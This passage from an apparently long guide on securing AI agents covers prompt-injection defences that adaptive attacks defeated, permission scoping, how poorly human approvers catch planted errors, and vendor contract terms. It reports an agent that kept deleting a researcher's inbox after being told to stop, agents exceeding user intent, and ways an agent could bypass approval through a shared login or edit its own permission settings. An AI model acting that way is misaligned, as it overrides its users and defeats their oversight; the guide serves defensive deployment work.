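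There is poor evidence that detecting prompt injection makes it safe to leave all three permissions in place, though a vendor may claim that it does. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences and kept adjusting their attacks until they got through. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a separate competition with 500 participants, human attackers beat every defence.

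Filters also struggle with attacks that look like ordinary business messages. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter on 8,400 professional emails, built in pairs that differed only in a clause where one version asserted an authority that the other didn't. The filter scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was deliberately hard, and a filter that sees only the email lacks the context to judge whether a request is appropriate. But support agents do get messages like these, such as "My manager has already approved this refund," which might be true.

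Models have improved since some of these tests. Anthropic said in July 2026 that attack success rates keep falling but are not zero. Real attacks are still less common than research demonstrations. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. Sophos, which sells security products, also says that no widely understood disaster at a large company has followed. A filter is worth having, but the agent's limits should still hold when the filter misses an attack.

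A better approach may eventually let agents keep all three permissions. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that the agent can't silently treat text in a ticket as a command. The vendor would have to build this into its harness, so a customer can only request it.

In the meantime, the company can make the support agent's permissions less dangerous without removing any of them. The lookup tool could accept a ticket number instead of a customer's name, and return only the record of the logged-in customer who opened the ticket. Replies could go only to the address on that customer's account, and refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The company's own systems must enforce these restrictions. An attacker who took over the agent could then get little more than their own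 data and an undeserved refund of up to $100. People already try to get such refunds from human support staff.

### Starting small

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, starting with limited access and autonomy and adding more in stages. The customer should keep evaluating the agent and remove access if it fails. They want designers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work can't move into riskier work by itself, and they put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether the company needs the task at all. For example, a company that issues 100 refunds a day because its website shows the wrong delivery dates would do better to fix the website.

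The support agent goes beyond a strict reading of this advice, even with the cap, because it handles both money and personal data. A company that followed the agencies closely would limit it to general questions. The agencies wrote for governments and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary businesses, so a retailer could reasonably let the agent issue small refunds, but it should record that decision.

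Anthropic itself enables the agent for a small group of users, monitors the records of what it does, and then expands access. OpenAI recommends expanding access only after the customer has documented how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval, and has confirmed that monitoring and recovery will still work with the wider access.

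For the support agent, the company might start with drafts, then allow refunds of up to $25 for logged-in customers, and later raise the limit to $100. The company can't judge any of these stages while the agent shares an account, because it won't know which refunds were the agent's.

A trial without errors is also weaker evidence than it seems. By the same calculation as for the prompt instruction, 3,000 correct refunds in 30 days are still compatible with one wrong refund every ten days. The company can tolerate that rate with a $100 cap, but it would need better evidence to raise the cap to $2,000. It should also run its own attacks on the agent before each expansion. If the vendor changes the model, the company should return to an earlier stage until it has repeated the tests.

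### When the vendor sets the limit

Sometimes the vendor says that its product is unsuitable for certain work. A customer should treat such a statement as a firm upper limit on scope, since it would be hard to defend using an agent for something its own maker warned against. These exclusions change quickly, so the customer has to check the statement's date.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned organisations that needed audit trails for compliance not to enable Cowork for regulated workloads, because Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API didn't capture its activity. The Compliance API lets a customer retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. Anthropic has since filled much of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces a beta for Enterprise customers that returns prompts, responses and tool activity.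 By late November 2026, *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed Cowork sessions as captured and no longer carried the general warning.

American health providers need a contract called a business associate agreement before a vendor handles patient data for them. Anthropic's agreement covers Cowork only on eligible Enterprise plans, only in sessions on the user's own computer, and only after the account's primary owner has applied a special configuration, which makes cloud sessions unavailable. The agreement covers only the organisation that accepted it. Anthropic still advises all users against giving Cowork access to files with sensitive information, which rules out a good deal of office work if a company takes it literally.

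A control that does exist can also have exceptions. Cowork follows the customer's network restrictions except when it uses its web search and web fetch tools or MCP connectors. A customer that has limited where Cowork can send data should turn off whichever of these it doesn't need and check the others separately.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told customers of Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, "Do not use Atlas with regulated, confidential, or production data." Atlas produced no Compliance API logs and was outside OpenAI's security certifications, among other gaps. OpenAI advised customers to run a small pilot with non-sensitive test data and no production credentials.

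That exclusion disappeared along with the product. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI set 9 August 2026 as the closing date and moved Atlas's agentic browsing into its ChatGPT desktop app. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT Atlas is shutting down and it has some homework left* (2026) adds that browser automation was also moving into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that had banned Atlas by name may now have the same capability in an app it already allows. Its rule should describe the capability instead, for example "no agent may browse while logged in to systems that hold customer data", and the company should then check the new products' terms.

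### When the scope is too narrow

A narrow scope has drawbacks, including some for security. Anthropic warns that refusing requests for agents leads to shadow adoption, in which employees use tools that the security team can't monitor and generally can't switch off. OpenAI also says that controls that get in the way of legitimate work can push people towards less governed tools. Both companies sell agents, so they benefit when customers approve them, and neither gives figures for how often this happens. Their claim is still plausible because many employees already build agents inside other software without the security team's knowledge.

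Support staff who find the approved agent useless might paste customer complaints into a personal chatbot account. The company would then have no log, no cap and no contract covering the data. A strict limit can therefore increase the total risk even though it makes the approved agent safer. The company should check which AI services its staff connect to before and after it tightens a limit.

The company should also start with the limits that disrupt service least. Cutting the maximum refund from $2,000 to $100 greatly reduces exposure and affects few customers. Removing the agent's access to order histories would also reduce exposure, but the agent could answer few tickets without them. The company can use a month of logs to find permissions the agent never uses and remove them without affecting service.

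When a limit does get in the way, the company should respond quickly. Anthropic found that people outside its engineering teams were building their own agents for compliance work. It let them continue on an internal platform where the security team could see the results, and it attributes most unapproved adoption to slow official routes. OpenAI recommends letting the operator see which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. In the support team's case, a blocked $110 refund should come with a note that the $100 cap stopped it and the name of someone who can issue it that day. If dozens of valid refunds between $100 and $150 are blocked each week, the company has a good reason to consider a $150 cap, which at 120 refunds a day would raise the daily maximum to $18,000.

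## Does human approval work as a substitute?

The caps in the previous section limit the cost of a bad refund but don't prevent it. The company in the invented refund example could also require a person to approve refunds before the agent issues them. Relying on people in this way is already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

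### Before, during and after an action

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want people to be able to approve an agent's decisions before they take effect, monitor and interrupt the agent while it runs, and audit and reverse its actions afterwards. People often call all three "human in the loop", but only approval can replace pre-execution enforcement.

Monitoring is usually too slow. At 600 calls an hour, the support agent makes one every six seconds, so a supervisor who needs half a minute to notice a problem and stop the agent lets about five more calls through. Monitoring suits long tasks better, because an interruption can save the rest of a long coding job but can't reverse a refund the support agent has already issued. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of the coding agent approve fewer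 individual steps than beginners but interrupt it more often.

Reviewing an action afterwards works when the company can undo it or can tolerate a few mistakes while it learns from them. It also takes less reviewer time, because the reviewer can check a sample, and no customer has to wait.

### An approval the agent can't skip

A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. Yan (2026) uses the incident in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* to show that telling an agent to ask for permission doesn't force it to ask.

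*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tests five commercial agents. It separates how a system asks for the user's decision from how it enforces the answer. One category covers systems with no known enforcement, which rely on the agent's best effort to comply. In a demonstration, such a system could look the same as one with real enforcement. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

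For the refund company, a reliable approval step needs a payment login that the agent can't use. The agent writes each proposed refund to a queue, and a separate program issues the refund only after a person approves it. If the agent can still reach the payment system through the shared service account, it can bypass the approval step. The company can test the approval step by denying one trial refund, leaving another unanswered, and telling the agent to issue a third without asking.

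People also have to decide in advance which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the system's designers or operators should make this decision, never the agent. An agent that decided for itself could mistake a fraudulent refund for a routine one, and the same error would lead it to issue the refund without asking for approval.

The agent must not be able to change what triggers an approval request either. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help run scientific workflows. By default, an agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but needs permission to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, where it could change its own permission settings.

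Approval does little to restore attribution or revocation. If a refund goes out without approval, the approval record doesn't show which program on the shared account issued it. A reviewer who suspects an attacker has taken over the agent can deny every refund, but the agent can still use the shared login for anything that doesn't need approval, such as reading customer records.

### How often to ask

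The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say agents should not be able to take high-impact actions without prior human approval. Their examples include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For high-stakes actions, they want both a person and several agents to agree.

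Cloudflare argues that approvals should be rare, because people learn to click "approve" without reading when almost every prompt is harmless. Its example is User Account Control in Windows, which asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. In Cloudflare's access model, fixed rules allow actions within the task's limits and refuse everything else. People set or change those limits for future tasks, and they approve the few high-risk actions that the limits already permit.

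These positions overlap. Cloudflare keeps approval for high-risk actions, and the agencies don't ask for it on routine ones. They differ most over actions that are both frequent and potentially serious, such as outbound connections, which an agent may open hundreds of times a day. Under the agencies' list, a person would review at least some of these, while Cloudflare would use an allowlist. Cloudflare has the better argument here, even though it sells network controls.

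*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. Every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention and makes the next approval a little more automatic. Referring more actions can therefore make the system less safe, and the safest approach is to refer only some of them.

But Cloudflare's alternative needs something that can enforce fixed rules before an action runs, and these customers' vendors don't provide that control. The customers therefore can't just ask for human approval less often. They first have to put the rules into systems they control, such as a refund limit in the payment system, and then have people decide the cases that the rules can't.

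### What an acceptance rate proves

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026, it put the figure at 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

An acceptance rate can't prove that users click through by reflex, although Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many do, and it may well be right. Suppose one refund in 100 is wrong and reviewers never refuse a valid one. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of refunds, one who catches 70% of the errors would approve 99.3%, and one who never looks at the screen would approve 100%. The rate mostly reflects how often the agent is right, so a company can't judge its reviewers without knowing how many requests they should have refused.

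Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and recognizing that preference is much easier than spotting a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

The figures on users who avoid the prompts are stronger evidence, since a prompt that never appears can't stop anything. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. A company that relies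 on approvals should remove these options for the actions it cares about.

### Do people notice the errors?

Researchers have to plant errors to find out how often reviewers catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

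Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second model evaluates actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed.

The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so a careful engineer on a live system would probably catch more than 13.6%. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly also see more prompts. Anthropic sells the product that did better and has since made auto mode the default in most of its apps on several plans.

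Auto mode's results on real work are more mixed. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so human approval does catch real problems. The article reporting the test calls sandboxing, which isolates the agent's tools, safe but laborious to maintain, and gives no measurements of it.

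In August, Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems. This fits with the experiment, because an engineer checking one important change is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt.

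Yan's experiment is closer to the refund example because it used everyday actions and people from outside the software industry. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of those that went beyond the task.

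Some of these were harmless, such as the assistant's offer to call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people accepted. Without that action, the share falls to about 32%, which still includes people who let the assistant read private messages or buy a $25 lounge pass. No real money or data was at risk, so participants may have been more relaxed than usual.

Participants were no stricter when they saw fewer prompts. In a second group, a model handled the safest actions and referred only ten to the participant, including all seven excessive ones, of which the group approved 46.1%. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, mostly choosing "ask", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about. Yan can't say why, and the third group saw only the actions that its own rules had referred. All three groups felt equally in control.

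Careful effort doesn't always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers warned participants that the supplied tests covered only the basics, and in some tasks the agent's code had a defect that those tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

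They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it couldn't have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced a result that showed the defect but didn't recognise it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the difference is the time spent making the fix.

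A better display may not be enough to make human approval an adequate substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent. They used either the agent's ordinary log or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new display helped them find errors faster, but their accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%.

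The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study is small, but it is a good reason to test an approval screen before trusting it.

### What the reviewer needs to see

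*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what the agent is doing. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because they learn very little from a familiar service's name. A prompt like "Allow the agent to use Payments?" is nearly useless. For a refund, the screen should show at least the following:

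| Detail | Example | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | Refund to a card, final once sent | The customer asked for an exchange |
| Target | The order number and what was in the order | The agent picked the wrong order |
| Amount | $85 of a $90 purchase | Only one $20 item was faulty |
| Destination | The card used for the purchase | The money would go to someone else |
| Origin of the request | The customer's own message and login status | The instruction came from an attachment or another person |

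Approval prompts can be misleading, so these details should come from the company's own records, not the agent's summary. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

The screen should also show any records that could contradict the request. If the customer says a parcel never arrived, the reviewer needs the courier's record and any earlier refunds on the same order. Dissanayake's participants often checked things that could not have exposed the error, and a reviewer with two minutes for each refund won't have time to work out what to look for.

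### Who may approve, and for how long

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact percentages are unreliable because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but it makes sense that more skilled programmers fixed more defects. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The refund company should therefore choose approvers who know its refund policy well enough to decide the case without the agent, even if they know little about AI.

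The approver should also have time for the job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that people who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while judging the safety of each step. A support worker with a target for closing tickets is a poor choice to approve refunds on those tickets. A colleague without that target would be better, as long as the company names someone to cover absences and makes clear who is responsible for a wrong approval.

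Each approval should cover one exact refund and expire soon, perhaps after 15 minutes. Cloudflare's design freezes the complete request before anyone authorises it and then runs that same request, so the agent can't change the amount in between. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones, and recommends reassessing the task after each approved step that exceeds the agent's usual limits.

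If nobody answers an approval request, it should lapse without a refund, and the ticket should go to a member of staff so that the customer still gets a reply. If unanswered requests were approved by default, anyone could get refunds through by flooding the queue with tickets.

The agent also shouldn't be able to resubmit a refused refund until someone gives in. Claude Code's auto mode has a similar limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

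Yan suggests a countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. If the user does nothing, the action is approved by default, so a countdown is wrong for card refunds. It would suit the delayed store credit from the previous section.

### 200 minutes a day

Suppose the company sends all 100 of the agent's daily refunds to a reviewer, who spends two minutes on each. That takes 200 minutes a day, or about 40% of one person's working time. Suppose also that one refund in 100 is wrong and that the reviewer catches 70% of the errors. Over 90 days, the agent proposes about 90 wrong refunds. The reviewer stops about 63 of them, and the company pays the other 27.

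The company could instead review only refunds above a threshold, say $80, which would be about ten a day and take 20 minutes. If errors are spread evenly across refunds, the reviewer would see only nine of the 90 wrong ones, but might see half of them if fraud and confusion are more common in large claims.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | All 100 reviewed | Ten reviewed, errors spread evenly | Ten reviewed, half the errors among them |
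|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 77 | 89 | 84 |
| 40% | 54 | 86 | 72 |
| 70% | 27 | 84 | 59 |
| 90% | 9 | 82 | 50 |

The table shows how many wrong refunds go out in 90 days. The 14% row is close to the result for Anthropic's testers, and the 40% row is close to the result for Dissanayake's programmers. Neither group was reviewing refunds, so the rows give only a plausible range.

A better reviewer helps little if most of the errors are in refunds they don't check. If errors were spread evenly across 100 refunds a day, someone who checked ten a day perfectly would stop nine wrong refunds in 90 days. Someone who checked all 100 but caught only 14% of the errors would stop about 13. To stop as many errors as a reviewer who checks all 100 and catches 70%, a reviewer who checks ten and catches 90% would need those ten to contain 78% of the errors.

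Selective review looks much better once the company counts the reviewer's time. Checking every refund takes 300 hours over the 90 days. At the average of $40, the 63 mistaken refunds it stops are worth $2,520, or $8.40 per hour of review, which is probably less than the reviewer earns. Checking ten a day takes 30 hours. If those refunds average $90 and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors among them, review saves about $19 an hour if errors are spread evenly across all refunds, and about $95 an hour if half of all errors are among the refunds checked.

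Reviewers also reject actions they should approve. In Yan's study, the people who reviewed every action blocked about 6% of the actions the task required. At that rate, the refund reviewer would reject about six valid refunds a day and stop less than one wrong one. Trained staff who can see the order history should do better, but the company needs to count these mistakes too.

Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A customer choosing between two agents should therefore measure the review workload in a trial.

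For this company, having staff approve every refund is a poor use of their time. The $100 cap already limits each loss, so it makes more sense to require approval for refunds above $80 and for any that conflict with the records, such as a second refund on the same order. The company should also require approval for a few smaller refunds chosen at random, because an attacker who learns the threshold will stay below it. To avoid delaying customers, staff can check another sample after payment to see whether the assumed error rate of one in 100 is right.

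The company can measure its own catch rate as Anthropic did, by planting errors. Planting one fake wrong refund each working day gives 50 tests in ten weeks. The queue must discard these refunds even if the reviewer approves them. If the reviewer catches 35 of the 50, the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake's participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at best. If the catch rate stays low after reviewers have seen their results, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help much. The company should shorten the queue, improve the evidence on the screen or lower the cap.

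## How can a vendor be held to a migration date?

Human approval, tight limits and a customer-run gateway all take work every week. Most customers accept that work because they expect the vendor to supply the missing control eventually. Without an agreed date, the temporary measures can easily last as long as the contract.

### Roadmaps, targets and obligations

A roadmap statement describes what a vendor plans to build, and a target date is when it hopes to finish. Neither entitles the customer to anything if the plan changes. A contractual obligation sets out what the vendor must deliver, by when, and what the customer receives if it doesn't. In a sales meeting, "it's coming in the second quarter" could be any of these, so the customer has to ask which it is and get the answer in writing.

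Many standard contracts settle this question in the vendor's favour. *Common use of Future Functionality Clause in Contracts*, from the contract-terms website Law Insider, lists 138 contracts with the same wording. In it, the customer agrees that its purchases do not depend on features the vendor may add later or on the vendor's public statements about them. Law Insider's *Future Functionality* shows nearly identical wording in a Salesforce partner agreement. A customer that bought an agent because of a slide about next year's security features may therefore have agreed that its purchase did not depend on that slide.

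Payment terms can make this worse. Under the subscription agreement of Optro (2026), a software vendor, customers can't cancel orders, get refunds or withhold fees, with a few exceptions, such as certain warranty claims. A customer that stops paying under such terms because a feature is late could itself be in breach. Any commitment to a date therefore belongs in the signed order, with a statement that it overrides the standard clauses on future features, cancellation and refunds.

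### Why vendors avoid dates

Vendors may resist firm dates because engineering work often runs late and a commitment to one customer limits their freedom to change plans for the others. Promising a feature can also delay when a vendor records part of its revenue. Revenue rules don't forbid such promises, though sales staff may say they do.

Under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue from customers, a vendor records revenue as it delivers what it promised. RSM's *Revenue Recognition in the Technology Industry* (2026) explains that the vendor must first identify every promised product or service, including specified updates. If the customer could benefit from a promised item on its own, and the item isn't just an input to something else in the contract, the vendor must normally assign it a share of the price.

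Suppose a vendor sells a one-year subscription for $120,000 and promises to add an identity module after nine months. Sold separately, the subscription would cost $120,000 and the module $30,000. The vendor divides the price in the same proportion, which gives $96,000 to the subscription and $24,000 to the module. It then records $8,000 a month in revenue for the first nine months instead of $10,000, and $16,000 a month for the last three. The total doesn't change, but after nine months the vendor has recorded $18,000 less than it would have without the promise. If the module is late, the vendor has to wait longer to record the $24,000.

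The effect can be more abrupt for software that customers install themselves. The vendor usually records the licence fee as revenue at the start, so a promised extra reduces the current quarter's revenue.

An informal promise doesn't avoid the vendor's accounting problem. KPMG notes that vendors can promise upgrades implicitly, through their usual business practices, and RSM says that a contract can be oral. This may be one reason the standard clauses disclaim public comments as well as written plans. A salesperson who offers a side letter instead of a contract term therefore gives the customer less protection without solving the accounting problem.

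But the accounting objection is weak for many safety controls. According to PwC's *Revenue recognition*, a guide for software companies, updates to hosted software that many customers share are generally not a separate item, though a promise of an additional service might be. Extending an existing log to cover one more product would probably count as ordinary maintenance, while an identity module with its own price probably wouldn't. The customer can ask the vendor's finance team which case applies, since the salesperson may not know.

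Penalties for delay also affect the vendor's accounts. PwC treats service credits, which reduce a customer's bill when the service falls short, as a variable part of the price. The vendor has to estimate these credits and exclude from its reported revenue any amount it may later have to reverse.

Giving a customer the right to leave early has little effect on the monthly revenue a hosted vendor records. In a PwC example, a customer can end a three-year, $90,000 subscription with 30 days' notice. The vendor records $2,500 a month whether the accountants treat the contract as lasting three years or one month. However, the exit right prevents the vendor from including the later months in the future contracted revenue it discloses, a figure investors watch. A right to leave only if the vendor misses a migration date is much narrower, so a vendor that refuses it probably doubts it can meet the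 date.

### How the Cowork logging gap closed

A vendor can close a gap without promising a date, as with Anthropic's missing logs for Claude Cowork. On 17 July 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that neither its Compliance API nor its formal audit logs captured Cowork activity. It called this logging an important customer need but gave no date for adding it. In the meantime, customers could use the live event stream.

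Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the fix. Coverage of Cowork sessions in the cloud entered beta on 3 August, 17 days after the statement. Coverage of sessions on users' own computers followed on 11 August, and both left beta on 26 August.

The missing date turned out not to mean a long further wait, but customers that needed the records from the start had already waited a long time. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which cover its apps, date Cowork's first preview to 12 January and its general release to 9 April. Full coverage came 139 days after the general release, and nobody outside the company could have planned around it.

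Whether the gap has closed for a particular customer depends on what that customer needed. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists Cowork transcripts for Enterprise plans only, so a company that uses Cowork on a Team plan still can't get them this way. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the API also leaves out:

- sessions that ended before capture began for the organisation
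- local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retains no data
- anything on the user's computer that the session never sent to Anthropic
- images, PDFs and the model's reasoning

By default, it truncates each tool input and each piece of text in a tool's result at 10,000 bytes, but a customer can request a limit about a hundred times higher.

A vendor that had promised "Cowork in the Compliance API" would therefore have kept its promise, but a vendor that had promised a record of everything Cowork does on an employee's computer would still owe the customer that control.

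These transcripts also don't stop anything. Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation contrasts them with inference hooks, which send each covered prompt to the customer's own security server before the model processes it. The server can refuse the prompt, but it doesn't check the tool call the model then produces, so a customer that needs pre-execution enforcement should consider this difference before accepting a hook.

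A vendor can also reduce what a control does after delivering it. On 24 September, Anthropic removed file names and document titles from the Compliance API's activity feed, including from older entries. Customers can still look up those names and titles with a key that has wider access. The change may well protect privacy, but an alert that searched the feed for a sensitive file name would have stopped working. A commitment should therefore require the vendor to keep the control working and to give notice before changing it.

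### What a usable commitment contains

Suppose a company uses a vendor-hosted agent to enter supplier invoices. The vendor's platform connects all the company's agents to the accounts system with one key, but the vendor is willing to promise per-agent credentials. The table compares hard-to-enforce wording for this promise with wording the company could use.

| Part | Hard to enforce | Usable |
|---|---|---|
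| Exact control | "Improved agent identity" | Each agent has its own credential, which the customer can limit and revoke separately |
| Acceptance test | "Working as designed" | The customer revokes one credential; that agent's calls fail within five minutes and the others keep working |
| Availability | "Available to customers" | Included in the customer's current plan at no extra charge, and out of beta |
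| Milestones | "Phased delivery" | Design by 31 January 2027, test version by 31 March, full release by 30 June |
| Reports | "Regular updates" | A written report each month, and notice of an expected delay within five working days |
| Consequence | "Reasonable efforts" | Credits from 1 July; from 1 October, a right to leave with a refund of prepaid fees |

The acceptance test needs the most thought because it determines whether the vendor has finished. The customer should run it in its own account, with its own settings, since a control that works in a vendor's demonstration may not work there. Anthropic similarly advises security teams to ask vendors what they can show working in the customer's systems today.

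To test a log such as Cowork's, the company could start a session that contains an unusual code word, have the agent use a tool, and then look for the code word and the tool use in the transcript. Anthropic says new sessions usually appear within minutes, so the test should allow for a short delay. It should also include an input of more than 10,000 bytes, to check whether the end of the input is missing from the transcript.

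The test should use the same software that the company will use to collect the records every day, because the company can still lose records after the vendor has supplied the control. Anthropic warns that a customer can permanently miss a session if each request covers only sessions active since the exact time of the previous check, because the latest activity may not have reached the index yet. Each request should overlap the previous one by a few minutes.

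Milestones give early warning. If the vendor hasn't produced a design by the end of January, the customer has five months to look for another product. The milestones should be things the customer can inspect, such as a design document or a test version, because it can't verify a claim that the work is 60% complete.

### Consequences for delay

Credits are the easiest consequence to negotiate and usually the weakest. On a subscription of $10,000 a month, a 10% credit costs the vendor $1,000 for each month of delay, much less than an engineer's salary. Their main benefit may be that the vendor has to estimate what it will owe, which may lead someone in finance to ask whether the feature is on schedule.

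An exit right is stronger if the customer can use it. The contract should provide for a refund of prepaid fees, time to export data and at least a few months to leave. The customer also needs a tested alternative, because the vendor will know that a customer without one will probably accept another extension.

If the customer controls the account the agent uses, it can narrow the agent's scope without the vendor's consent. The invoice company could decide now that on 1 July the agent will lose its permission to submit payments unless it has passed the acceptance test. It can set the permission to expire automatically, so that someone has to decide to keep it. The department that relies on the agent then has a reason to press the vendor well before July. The contract should reduce the fee when the permission expires, or the customer will pay full price for a less useful agent.

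Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes some newer contract terms for AI agents. A "kill-switch" right lets the customer suspend the agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. A retraining window requires the vendor to update or retrain a model within a fixed time after someone finds a serious problem. The law firm also suggests requiring vendors to notify customers of material changes to the model.

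The suspension right is worth having alongside any migration date. The retraining window addresses a different problem, because a better-trained model still has no outside check on its tool calls. A customer that asks for pre-execution enforcement should not accept retraining instead.

### When the customer has little bargaining power

A small company that pays by card for a standard plan is unlikely to get any of these terms. Its best protection is usually a short contract. Suppose a vendor charges $10,000 a month on a three-year contract and $12,000 on a monthly one. A company that pays monthly for a year spends an extra $24,000 but avoids owing $240,000 for two more years of a product that may never get the control. It can ask again at renewal, and the vendor has more reason to listen because the customer can leave.

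The customer can also ask for the vendor's plans in writing, even if the reply isn't binding. A written reply that names the control and the quarter it is planned for is more useful than a conversation, and a refusal to answer is also informative. Several customers making the same request, perhaps through a user group or trade body, may get a better answer than one customer asking alone.

Somebody should then check the vendor's release notes every month. Anthropic's customers could have learned within days that Cowork transcripts were available, but a customer that reviewed its exceptions once a year might have kept a substitute for months after it stopped being necessary. AgenticAudit's *Cowork Integration* promotes a separate logging product by quoting Anthropic's old warning against using Cowork for regulated work. A customer that bought such a product before the transcripts were available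 should check what it still adds.

A customer with no enforceable date should plan as if the control will never arrive. It can still set its own date for tightening the agent's scope or moving to another product. An unenforceable roadmap isn't enough to justify a deployment that is acceptable only because a better control is expected.

### Do dates hold?

Even a deadline backed by an industry regulator can be postponed. In April 2015, the PCI Security Standards Council told companies that handle card data to stop relying on SSL and early versions of TLS by 30 June 2016. These protocols encrypt traffic between computers, and researchers had found flaws that no patch could adequately fix. In December 2015, the council postponed the deadline to 30 June 2018. It said the technical change had turned out to be simple, but that merchants, payment processors and banks had run into business problems.

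The council postponed the deadline but kept the related rules. Companies still couldn't use the old protocols in new systems. A company that used them in an existing system needed a written plan that explained where it used them, how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, how it watched for new flaws and when it would finish migrating. Service providers still had to offer a secure alternative by June 2016, two years before their customers had to switch.

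Customers of AI vendors can copy that gap between the two dates. If the vendor's deadline and the customer's date for switching off the old shared key are both in June, any delay by the vendor also delays the customer. Setting the vendor's deadline three months earlier leaves time for testing. While it waits, the customer should also refuse to connect new agents through the old key, because each one makes the migration larger.

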